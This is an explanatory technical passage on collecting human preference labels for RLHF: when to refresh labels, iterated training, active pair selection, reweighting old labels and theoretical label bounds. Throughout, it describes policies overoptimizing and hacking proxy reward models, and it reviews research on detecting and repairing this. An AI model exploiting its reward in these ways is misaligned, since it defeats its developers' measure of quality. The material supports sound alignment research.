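In the earlier three-response example, the reference policy gives a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model greatly overrates it. To correct this error, the team needs labels that compare the bad answer with one of the other two. Suppose the team pauses training, samples 1,000 pairs of responses from the current policy, and buys a label for each pair. The table shows how many of these labels would help correct the error if training were paused at the optimal policy for different values of β.

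| Policy when the team collects labels | Gold reward | Useful labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 2 |
| Optimum at β = 1.5 | 0.40 | 42 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.31 | 163 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | −1.68 | 206 |
| Optimum at β = 0.3 | −2.00 | 1 |

A team that collects new labels before the policy has moved pays for 998 labels that don't involve the error. If it waits until the gold reward peaks, near β = 1.5, it gets about 20 times as many useful labels. Waiting somewhat longer yields even more, and the team can then return to an earlier checkpoint, so the decline in quality wastes only computation. But by β = 0.3, almost every pair compares the bad answer with itself, so new labels can hardly help correct the policy when it is at its worst.

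Each collection, whatever its size, also requires setup such as arranging a contract and instructing the labelers. This makes very short intervals impractical for human labels, even where collecting that often would be informative.

### Early evidence for regular refreshes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues normally collected labels throughout training. In one test, they instead collected all the labels at the start, so the reward model learned only from early behaviour. In the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies.

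Bai and colleagues found a related problem in language models in 2022. Their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both responses had high scores, because its training data contained few such responses. They therefore regularly collected labels on responses from their newest policies, refitted the reward model and retrained the policy from its original starting point. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes weekly batches of human labels for the Claude and Llama 2 models.

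More rounds usually mean more labels, which would improve the reward model anyway. To separate the effect of fresh labels from that of more labels, Bai and colleagues compared two reward models trained on equal numbers of labels. One learned only from early models' responses, and the other from a mixture that included later policies' responses. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

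A long interval can also leave gaps in the labels. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot to run, using simulated labels on its current behaviour. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the policy trained between collections, so total training ranged from 1 to 8 million time steps. They then froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. Longer intervals produced better original policies but worse new ones. They call the second outcome a *relearning failure*.

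They suggest that the mix of behaviour in the labels is responsible. When labels were collected at long intervals, the policy was already running well at most collections, so most labels compared one good run with another. Few covered the progress from bad running to good, so the reward model gave poor guidance to a policy that started with random movements. The original policy no longer needed that guidance, because earlier versions of the reward model had already taught it to run.

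McKinney and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in simpler grid-based tasks. Language models are also less exposed to the problem because they are already competent after supervised training. But a team that restarts the policy in each round, as Bai and colleagues did, needs a reward model that is accurate on outputs from every stage between the supervised model and the newest policy, so it has reason to keep the old labels when adding new ones.

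### A prediction for several rounds

Gao and colleagues used their single-round curve, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), to predict how much refreshing should help. Suppose the policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers *d*/*k*, so the total gold reward is

$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

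Refreshing therefore adds *bd* log *k* to the gold reward. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 2.72, a single round reaches its peak of 1.36. Four rounds over the same distance add 0.5 × 2.72 × log 4, or about 1.9, for a total of 3.2.

The prediction assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The second assumption roughly matches what Gao and colleagues saw within single runs, where the KL distance grew with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew in proportion to the steps. They did not test either assumption over several rounds. The added term contains *b* but not *a*, so by their interpretation of the coefficients, collecting fresh labels would reduce damage from extremal Goodhart but not from regressional Goodhart.

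The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because log *k* grows without limit. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance per round but don't know what that distance is. The worked example may already be below it. Each of its four rounds covers a distance of 0.68, and the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the formula gives a higher gold reward for a larger *b*. This would mean a reward model more prone to overoptimization produces a better policy. The real gain from four rounds is therefore probably smaller than 1.9.

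The prediction also doesn't account for the extra labels that more rounds require. Keeping *a* and *b* constant implies that each round uses as many new labels as a single-round process would use in total. The proxies in the main 2022 experiment had 90,000 labels each, so four rounds would require 360,000.

If the team instead divides 90,000 labels among the rounds, each reward model is trained on fewer labels and is less accurate. In the 2022 experiment, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 labels, so a team that used only new labels in each round could run at most 45 rounds. The formula still predicts an extra 5.2 in gold reward for 45 rounds, although each reward model would barely do better than chance. At some smaller number of rounds, the loss from having fewer labels must outweigh the gain from having fresher ones. The formula has no term for the number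 of labels, so the team can't use it to find that point.

A team can reduce this trade-off by fitting each reward model to all the labels collected so far. With four equal rounds, the reward models would have 22,500, 45,000, 67,500 and 90,000 labels. Only the early rounds would be short of data, and the limit of 45 would no longer apply.

### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of labelling and training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using AlpacaFarm prompts and a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. They then fitted a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They repeated most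 versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

The most reliable version pooled all the labels and restarted the policy from the supervised model in each round. With each round, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, and the gold reward at a given KL distance increased. In most versions, the improvements were small after the third round. Some overoptimization remained in every version after the fourth round.

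Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on only the newest 1,000 labels, on an equal sample from every round with the total held constant, and on all the labels. Training on all the labels gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from every round was slightly better than using only the newest labels. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but in the fourth round it stayed positive with all three methods.

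Pooling had the advantage of more data, since its last reward model learned from 4,000 labels. The version with only the newest labels is better evidence that freshness matters, because its first and last reward models each learned from 1,000 labels and the policy started from the same supervised model both times. The main difference was which policy had written the labelled responses, and the collapse at high KL distances disappeared. However, this version had only four seeds. The experiment also didn't include a run that collected all 4,000 labels in one round, so it doesn't show whether four rounds are better than one for the same total number of labels.

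The team also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or the parameters did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling the labels. Pooling takes more computation to fit the reward model, whereas combining scores requires running several reward models throughout policy training.

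The choice of starting point for the policy mattered a great deal. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that sets the new starting parameters partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy:

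$$\theta_{\text{new start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{old start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{old end}}$$

With η = 0, the policy returns to its previous starting point, and with η = 1, it continues from where it stopped. Interpolating between the two improved the average in every round, but it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized badly.

The prediction by Gao and colleagues, in which each round continues from the last, relies on short rounds. The policies here trained well past their peaks before each refresh, which may explain why these results seem to contradict it. Continuing might work better if every round stopped near its peak, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for teams that don't restart from the supervised model. Restarting takes extra computation but no extra labels, so it is the safer choice when labels are the main expense.

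Average rewards can hide errors in the highest scores, which have the most influence on policy training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after scaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions became more alike at first and then diverged at high KL distances. This comparison can also miss errors, because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while ranking individual responses differently.

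### Dividing a fixed number of labels

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, varied the number of rounds but kept the total number of labels constant. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO. In each round, the current policy wrote new prompts and several responses to each, and an existing reward model, PairRM, chose the best and worst responses. Using more rounds with fewer pairs per round raised the best score and made training more stable. Beyond a certain point, smaller batches helped only slightly, and the team settled on 20,000 pairs per round.

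This supports collecting labels more often when the total number is fixed, but fresher responses may not be the only reason. Shen and colleagues also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy in each round. Resetting the reference policy can improve training on its own, as the earlier summarisation experiments showed, and Shen and colleagues credit both the fresher responses and the resets.

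The responses also grew much longer over the rounds. A single-round comparison suggests how much this can distort the results. Shen and colleagues trained one policy on other models' responses and another on its own, using PairRM as the judge for both. Training on its own responses raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 16.4% to 25.2%, but it also raised the average length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. With the benchmark's correction for length, the win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%, about a third of the uncorrected gain.

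Frequent refreshes could not correct this drift, because PairRM stayed the same. New responses gave the policy more chances to learn PairRM's preferences, including any preference for length, but no new information about what people want. Fresh human labels could reveal that people dislike the extra length, provided the labelers don't share the bias.

Shen and colleagues reduced the growth in length by changing the DPO loss. Let *s* be the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, under the current policy (*s*_θ) or the reference policy (*s*_ref). The new loss is

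$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

With α = 0, this is ordinary DPO. At the start of a round, the two policies are the same, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, while the new loss gives a weight of σ(αβ*s*_ref). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this weight is 0.73 for a pair with *s*_ref = 20 and 0.27 for a pair with *s*_ref = −20. Longer responses are usually less probable, so pairs in which PairRM chose the longer response tend to count less.

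The full method adds a term that keeps the chosen responses likely. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it had a length-corrected win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for another iterative method whose responses were slightly longer.

Yang and colleagues tested whether it is better to use more instructions in early or late training rounds. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO for three rounds, using PairRM as the gold reward model, and compared three ways of dividing 30,000 instructions among the rounds. The table shows each policy's win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval.

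| Instructions per round | Judged by PairRM | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000 each time | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

Yang and colleagues recommend collecting more of the labels in the early rounds, because a better early policy produces better responses for people to label later. That reasoning is plausible, but the differences in win rate are too small to confirm it. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate of 13% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gap in the table is 1.4 points, and which division is best depends on which of the two judges is used. An even split across rounds seems a reasonable default.

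### When the policy's responses become too similar

New labels are informative only if the two responses differ in ways that people care about. Policy training tends to make responses less varied, so later rounds can produce less informative pairs. Wolf and colleagues studied policies that continued training from round to round, and they attribute the failure of these policies partly to a fall in entropy, which measures how varied a policy's outputs are. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.64 when the responses came from various other models and 0.86 when both came from a single policy.

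Responses that are similar in quality take many more labels to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges prefer the better response 73% of the time if the true rewards differ by 1, and 52.5% of the time if they differ by 0.1. By the earlier formula for comparing checkpoints, telling these preferences from a tie takes about 37 labels in the first case and 3,100 in the second. Most of what a reward model could learn from a few labels on closely matched responses is noise.

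Pairs that the policy scores almost equally can be worth labelling, because people may clearly prefer one of the responses. When Yang and colleagues labelled randomly chosen pairs, the policy improved for one or two rounds and then got worse. When they sampled eight responses per prompt and labelled the pairs with the smallest difference in the rewards implied by the policy's probabilities, the policy improved in all three rounds.

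A lack of variety in a policy's responses can also mislead a team into thinking it no longer needs new labels. Wolf and colleagues discuss *performatively stable* reward models, which don't change when a team trains a policy against them, labels that policy's responses and refits the reward model. If the policy gives the same answer every time, each label compares that answer with itself. Every possible reward model then fits the labels equally well, so refitting gives no reason to change the current one, however wrong it is.

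A team can measure how similar the responses are before paying for labels. If they are too similar, the team can take one response in each pair from an older policy. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that training pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting policy.

### Repairing a reward with targeted labels

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also compare the current policy with an older one, but use the labels to correct an existing reward. They start with a reward that a person has written by hand, and learn a correction *g* to add to it:

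$$\hat r = r_{\mathrm{proxy}} + g$$

Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Collect labels that compare this policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy.
3. Refit *g* to all the labels so far.

If the policy has found a way to exploit the reward, the comparison is likely to expose it.

The fitting loss includes two penalties that keep the correction small. One discourages changing the reward for either behaviour in pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The other discourages changing the reward for the preferred behaviour in pairs that it ranked incorrectly. In the three-response example, the reward model scores the bad answer at 5 and the good one at 1. To fit a label that ranks the good answer higher, the correction could raise the good answer's score above 5 or lower the bad answer's score below 1. The second penalty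 favours lowering the bad answer's score, which corrects the actual error. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so they don't permanently prevent other corrections.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method with simulated labels on four control problems: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small grid world. After two updates, it beat every alternative on three of them. On the traffic task, it matched standard RLHF, which learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it equalled or beat every alternative on all four tasks. Several alternatives sometimes got worse as they received more labels.

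The repaired rewards also worked for training new policies with different random seeds, so they avoided the relearning failures McKinney and colleagues had found. Longer training against the repaired reward was harmless in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually made the policy worse in the insulin task. None of the tasks involved a language model. A team running RLHF could use the previous round's reward model as the proxy and learn a correction to it. But a fitted reward model may have many small errors instead of a few large ones, which would reduce the method's advantage.

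### Reweighting old labels

If a team can't afford new labels, it can refit the reward model to the old ones and give more weight to those that resemble the policy's current behaviour. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the loss on each label by an importance ratio:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

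The ratio corrects for the change of policy, as it does with old rollouts. The expected weighted loss over the old labels equals the expected loss over new labels on the current policy's responses.

Weighting helps because a reward model of limited size can't fit every comparison perfectly. Even with more labels of the same kind, the ordinary loss favours accuracy on the reference policy's typical responses, whereas the weighted loss favours accuracy on those the current policy tends to produce.

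In the three-response example, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the good answer 1.6 times as often as the reference policy, the adequate answer 0.6 times as often and the bad answer 89 times as often. A label comparing the good and adequate answers has a weight of about 1, and one comparing the good and bad answers has a weight of 146. But only about two of 1,000 old labels compare the bad answer with another. The correction would depend on those two labels, and there is a 14% chance that the data contain no such comparisons.

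The method's error guarantee has the same weakness. With *N* labels, the loss of the refitted reward model on the current policy's responses exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

*W* is the largest weight, *C* the largest possible loss on one label, δ the permitted chance of failure, and ℜ*_N* a measure of how easily the reward model can fit noise. If *W* doubles, keeping the second term the same requires four times as many labels. For long responses the ratios multiply over hundreds of tokens, so the largest weight can be very large. A common remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which introduces some bias but makes the result less dependent on a few labels. A power of one half would reduce the weight of 146 to 12.

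In principle, the reward model needs refitting after every policy update, but Ackermann and colleagues refit it only after a set number of updates to save computation. On Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm instructions, their method did better than ordinary PPO, DPO and two related methods, without any new labels. They don't claim that it always leads to the best policy. The method lets a team train for longer between label collections, as long as the old labels still cover most of the policy's responses.

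## Choosing which comparisons to label

Most RLHF systems sample two responses from the policy and send them to a judge, regardless of what the reward model predicts. This wastes labels. If the reward model correctly gives one response a 99% chance of winning, 99 labels in 100 only confirm the prediction and barely change the scores. With *active selection*, a team generates more responses than it will label and uses the reward model to pick the pairs whose labels should improve the reward model most.

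### Missing data and noisy judgement

A reward model's prediction near 50% can come from noise in human judgement or from a lack of data, so it doesn't always indicate a useful comparison to label. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." mean the same thing, so people would choose between them almost at random, and more labels wouldn't change that. If the responses are "Positive." and "Neutral.", people may clearly prefer one, and the reward model may be unsure only because it has too little data. More labels can reduce this *epistemic uncertainty*.

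We can tell the two cases apart with an ensemble of reward models, but not with a single one. The table shows invented predictions from four reward models of the chance that a judge prefers the first response.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." or "Positive sentiment." | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.00025 |
| "Positive." or "Neutral." | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.095 |

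The averages are equal, but the variance is 380 times as large for the second pair. Suppose the four models are equally credible at first, and the judge prefers "Positive." to "Neutral." Bayes' rule then raises the credibility of model 1 from 25% to 45% and that of model 3 from 25% to 35%, and lowers the other two to 10% each. A label on the first pair would leave every model between 24% and 26%.

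As with cautious scoring, an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members share. If every member overrated the bad answer as much as the reward model does in the three-response example, each would give it a 98% chance of beating the good one, and a variance-based rule would skip the one comparison that could correct them. Random selection would sometimes include it. Active selection therefore helps with errors on which the ensemble's members disagree, but it may miss the confident errors that do the most damage in policy training.

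### Which uncertainty to reduce

Choosing the pair with the highest variance, known as *infomax*, can use labels on responses that the policy should never give. The next table has invented scores from two reward models for four responses.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 |

The models disagree most about C and D. One gives C a 95% chance of beating D and the other gives it 5%, so the variance is 0.20. They give A a 73% and a 27% chance of beating B, so the variance is 0.05. Infomax would pick C and D, although both models already rank them below A and B.

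*Double Thompson sampling* avoids this. It draws one model at random from the ensemble and takes the response that model scores highest, then keeps drawing until a model scores a different response highest. Here it would always compare A with B. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested both rules with simulated labels. The small language model Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses per prompt, and each rule picked two of them for labelling. Double Thompson sampling needed fewer labels than infomax to reach a given win rate, and far fewer than random selection. However, the language model never changed. The final system gave the user whichever of 100 responses the reward model scored highest, so the experiment didn't test a policy that changes during training.

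The best rule also depends on who labels the comparisons. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses one rule for live users and another for hired annotators, because annotators can safely see poor but informative responses.

### A large experiment with simulated labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined active selection with continuous training of the policy. They started from a supervised Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, with one label per prompt. They simulated the human judge with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback. They sampled each choice from this model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the labels contained some noise.

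They compared four variants, all of which collected labels in batches of 64.

| Variant | Who writes the labelled responses | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the latest round | Every 400 batches, each time from scratch |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with active selection | After every batch |

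For each batch, the information-directed variant goes through five steps:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt, an ensemble of 100 members predicts which response the judge will prefer.
3. The simulated judge labels the pair with the highest variance.
4. The new labels update the reward model and the ensemble.
5. The reward model's scores update the policy, first on these prompts and then on 64 others that receive no labels in this step.

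The online variant is nearly the same but labels two of the sixteen responses at random.

A hundred separate reward models would take far too much computation, so the ensemble members share one language model and differ only in small networks on top of it. Each member adds the outputs of two of these networks to the main score. One network has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. The trained network learns to offset the random one on responses like those in the data, so the members give similar scores there. On unfamiliar responses, the random contributions remain and the scores differ. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters, but because all its members depend on the same language model, they can share that model's errors.

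The information-directed variant matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. The offline variant kept its best checkpoint according to the simulator, so poorly timed stopping doesn't explain the difference.

The tenfold gain isn't due to active selection alone, because the offline variant also lacks continuous updates. Online training without active selection already did much better than offline training. Only the comparison between the online and information-directed variants isolates the effect of choosing pairs. The periodic variant adds no information at 20,000 labels, because its first refresh comes after 25,600 and until then it is the same as offline training.

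### The late collapse of online training

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A team can go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse or delay it with a lower learning rate, but both remedies gave worse final policies than a small change to the update rule. For a prompt *x* and two responses *y* and *y′*, the new rule changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

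$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Here *p* is the reward model's predicted chance that *y* wins, and the KL term is a sum over the tokens of *y*. The small positive constant ε is the "affirmative nudge". Training uses each pair in both orders. If *p* is 0.8 for the better response, its signal without the nudge is +0.3 and the worse response's is −0.3. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the signals are +0.35 and −0.25, so training raises the better response's probability more strongly than it lowers the worse one's.

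Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but don't explain why. It may counteract a problem seen with DPO, where lowering a response's probability can shift probability to responses outside the data. The policy samples only from its five most likely tokens at each step, so extra weight on sampled responses moves probability back towards likely tokens and away from strange ones.

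It is also unclear whether the collapse is overoptimization. If it were, the proxy reward would have kept rising while the win rate fell, but the paper doesn't report the proxy reward. The reward model received fresh labels on the current policy's responses throughout, which should have limited overoptimization. Instability in the policy updates seems a more likely cause, since a constant unrelated to the reward model's accuracy fixed the problem.

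The anchor in the KL term is a moving average of the policy's own parameters:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{anchor}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{anchor}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With η = 0.99, an anchor behind a steadily moving policy lags by about 99 updates. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can go, much like regular resets of the reference policy. It also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. If the anchor gives two tokens half the probability each and the policy shifts to 99% and 1%, the usual divergence is 0.64 nats, but the reversed one is 1.61 because it heavily penalises giving low probability to a token that is likely under the anchor. This may help keep the sixteen responses different enough to be worth comparing.

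### How far to trust the gains

The same Gemini-based reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment has the same main limitation as the 2022 measurements with a gold reward model. A method that learns the Gemini-based model's preferences with a tenth of the labels may also learn its mistakes from equally few.

The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the policies overoptimized relative to real human judgement. The paper also doesn't report KL distances, which would show how far the policies drifted. The most direct test would be to have people compare outputs from the policy trained on 20,000 selected labels with those from the offline policy trained on 200,000.

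Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, based on a curve they fitted to each method's win rate *w* after *n* labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

Setting two such curves equal shows that the gain grows as a power of *n* that depends on the ratio of the two values of *b*. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The tenfold gain was measured, but the 1,000-fold gain is a projection and closer to a guess. It extends the offline curve to a billion labels, although no run used more than 200,000, and it assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate in the same way.

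Other teams can't easily check either number. The prompts are internal to Google, and Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. They developed all four variants by trial and error, so a different team might have found a stronger offline baseline.

The method would also be hard to run with hired annotators. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, or six years at one batch a week. It would better suit AI judges or a chatbot whose users give feedback all day. People may also struggle with the chosen pairs, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that selecting only for informativeness can produce questions that are hard to answer.

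Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active selection reported two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts. Their own larger figure isn't directly comparable, because it also includes the benefit of continuous training.

### Uncertain pairs or contrasting pairs

A pair that is informative for a reward model may be a poor one for training a policy directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for choosing pairs. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each wrote a response, and each method picked two of the responses. A large Qwen 3 model judged the responses. The team then used the labelled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

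Two of the rules are new and are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* draws scores at random from the ensemble's range twice, then pairs the best response in one draw with the worst in the other. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest gap between the highest plausible score for one response and the lowest plausible score for the other.

The table shows the gain over the starting model for seven of the rules. The policy score is an average over four benchmarks, and the starting model scored 0.506. The reward model score is from RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models recognise the better response. That score started at 0.290.

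| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen 3 over small Qwen 3 | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

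Infomax produced a worse policy than random selection, and so did double Thompson sampling, which tended to pair two strong responses. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the new rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, where the highest-variance pairs worked well. The reason may be that the two projects used the labels differently. DPO trains the policy directly on the selected pairs, so it benefits from a clear contrast. Asghari and colleagues used the selected pairs mainly to improve a reward model, then trained the policy partly on the responses it scored highest and lowest. The candidates also differed. With 30 models to choose from, infomax mostly picked responses from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict. In the DeepMind experiment, every candidate came from the current policy.

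The advantage of the new rules is less certain for reward models. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the rules' reward model gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the main comparison. The policy gains held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

The best DPO policy came from the approach in the last row of the table, which uses no labels and simply assumes that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model writes better responses than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. This complicates any claim about label efficiency, because much of what DPO learned in these experiments may have been to write like a strong model, which requires little information about human preferences. The same approach did much worse with IPO and another direct method, SimPO, while the two new rules stayed among the best. The policy experiments don't show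 whether better-chosen labels delay overoptimization in RLHF, because no people labelled the data and the experiments didn't train against a fitted reward model. Melikidze and colleagues caution that stronger reward models may increase the risk of overoptimization.

### Exploration and regret

Theorists study active selection by asking how much a policy loses while it is still learning. The *regret* after *T* labels is the total shortfall of the policies used along the way:

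$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big]$$

*J* is the true reward minus the KL penalty, π\* is the best policy by that measure, and π*ₜ* is the policy in use when the team collects label *t*. Regret matters most when live users see the responses, because those users experience the shortfall.

Many algorithms explore by *optimism*, treating an uncertain response as if it were as good as the data allow. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that this can fail when feedback comes from comparisons. Suppose response A is worth 1, B and C are worth 0, and nobody has yet compared A with anything. The algorithm is optimistic about how much better B and C might be than A, so it generates both often. It then samples its pairs from B and C and learns only how they compare with each other. There is at least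 a 16% chance that this continues for a number of rounds exponential in the largest possible reward divided by β, which is about 11,000 rounds when that ratio is 10.

Always comparing the current policy with the fixed reference policy doesn't solve the problem. If the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible response, every decent response beats it, and the labels don't show which decent response is best. Li and Yan instead take one response from the current policy and one from the policy just before it, so the standard of comparison improves during training. They prove that the regret is then at most of order

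$$\big(\tau + \kappa^{\beta}\, T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}\big)\cdot \mathrm{poly}(A, r_{\max}, \log T)$$

*A* is the number of possible responses, *r*_max the largest possible reward, and τ and κ measure how badly the reference policy conflicts with human preferences. The last factor is a polynomial, so the bound, unlike earlier guarantees, does not grow exponentially in *r*_max/β.

Dividing by *T* gives the average shortfall, which shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(β+2). Halving it takes about four times as many labels when β is close to zero and eight times as many when β = 1. The bound is little help in estimating how many labels a language model would need, because the analysis covers a single prompt and *A* would be extremely large. The advice about pairs is more useful, and it agrees with the earlier finding that one response from an older policy can make a comparison more informative.

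In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose comparisons in batches that people can label in parallel, which avoids updating after every label. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so their measure of uncertainty depends on the chosen pairs but not on the labels. An algorithm can therefore avoid redundant pairs before any labels arrive.

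### Fewer labels through KL regularization

The KL penalty may reduce the number of labels needed. Without a penalty, getting within ε of the best possible reward generally takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε². *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a penalty of weight β, it can take a number proportional to 1/(βε), once ε is small enough. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth would then take 10 times as many labels instead of 100.

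The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward. A tiny error that reverses the order of the top two responses shifts their probabilities only slightly, whereas without the penalty it would move all the probability from one to the other. If two responses are equally likely under the best policy, and the reward model's estimate of the difference between their rewards is off by a small amount Δ, the shortfall is about Δ²/(8β). Since the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels, the shortfall does too.

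Their algorithm needs only two rounds. The team labels responses from the reference policy, trains an intermediate policy, labels its responses, and refits the reward model to everything. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of labels is

$$e^{B}\Big(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2} + \frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon}\Big)$$

*B* is the largest possible reward, and *D*² measures how poorly the reference policy's responses cover what the reward model has to learn. Here, poor coverage adds to the number of labels, whereas in earlier results it multiplied that number. With *D*² = 100, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is 200, but it would be 10,000 if *D*² were multiplied by 1/(βε) instead of added to it.

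The benefit largely disappears at the penalties that developers use. At β = 0.02, near the best values for InstructGPT, the first term in the bracket alone is 250,000. The faster rate also applies only when ε is smaller than about β. The shortfall is relative to the best penalised policy. A stronger penalty makes that policy easier to reach with few labels, but it also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy and may lower its true reward.

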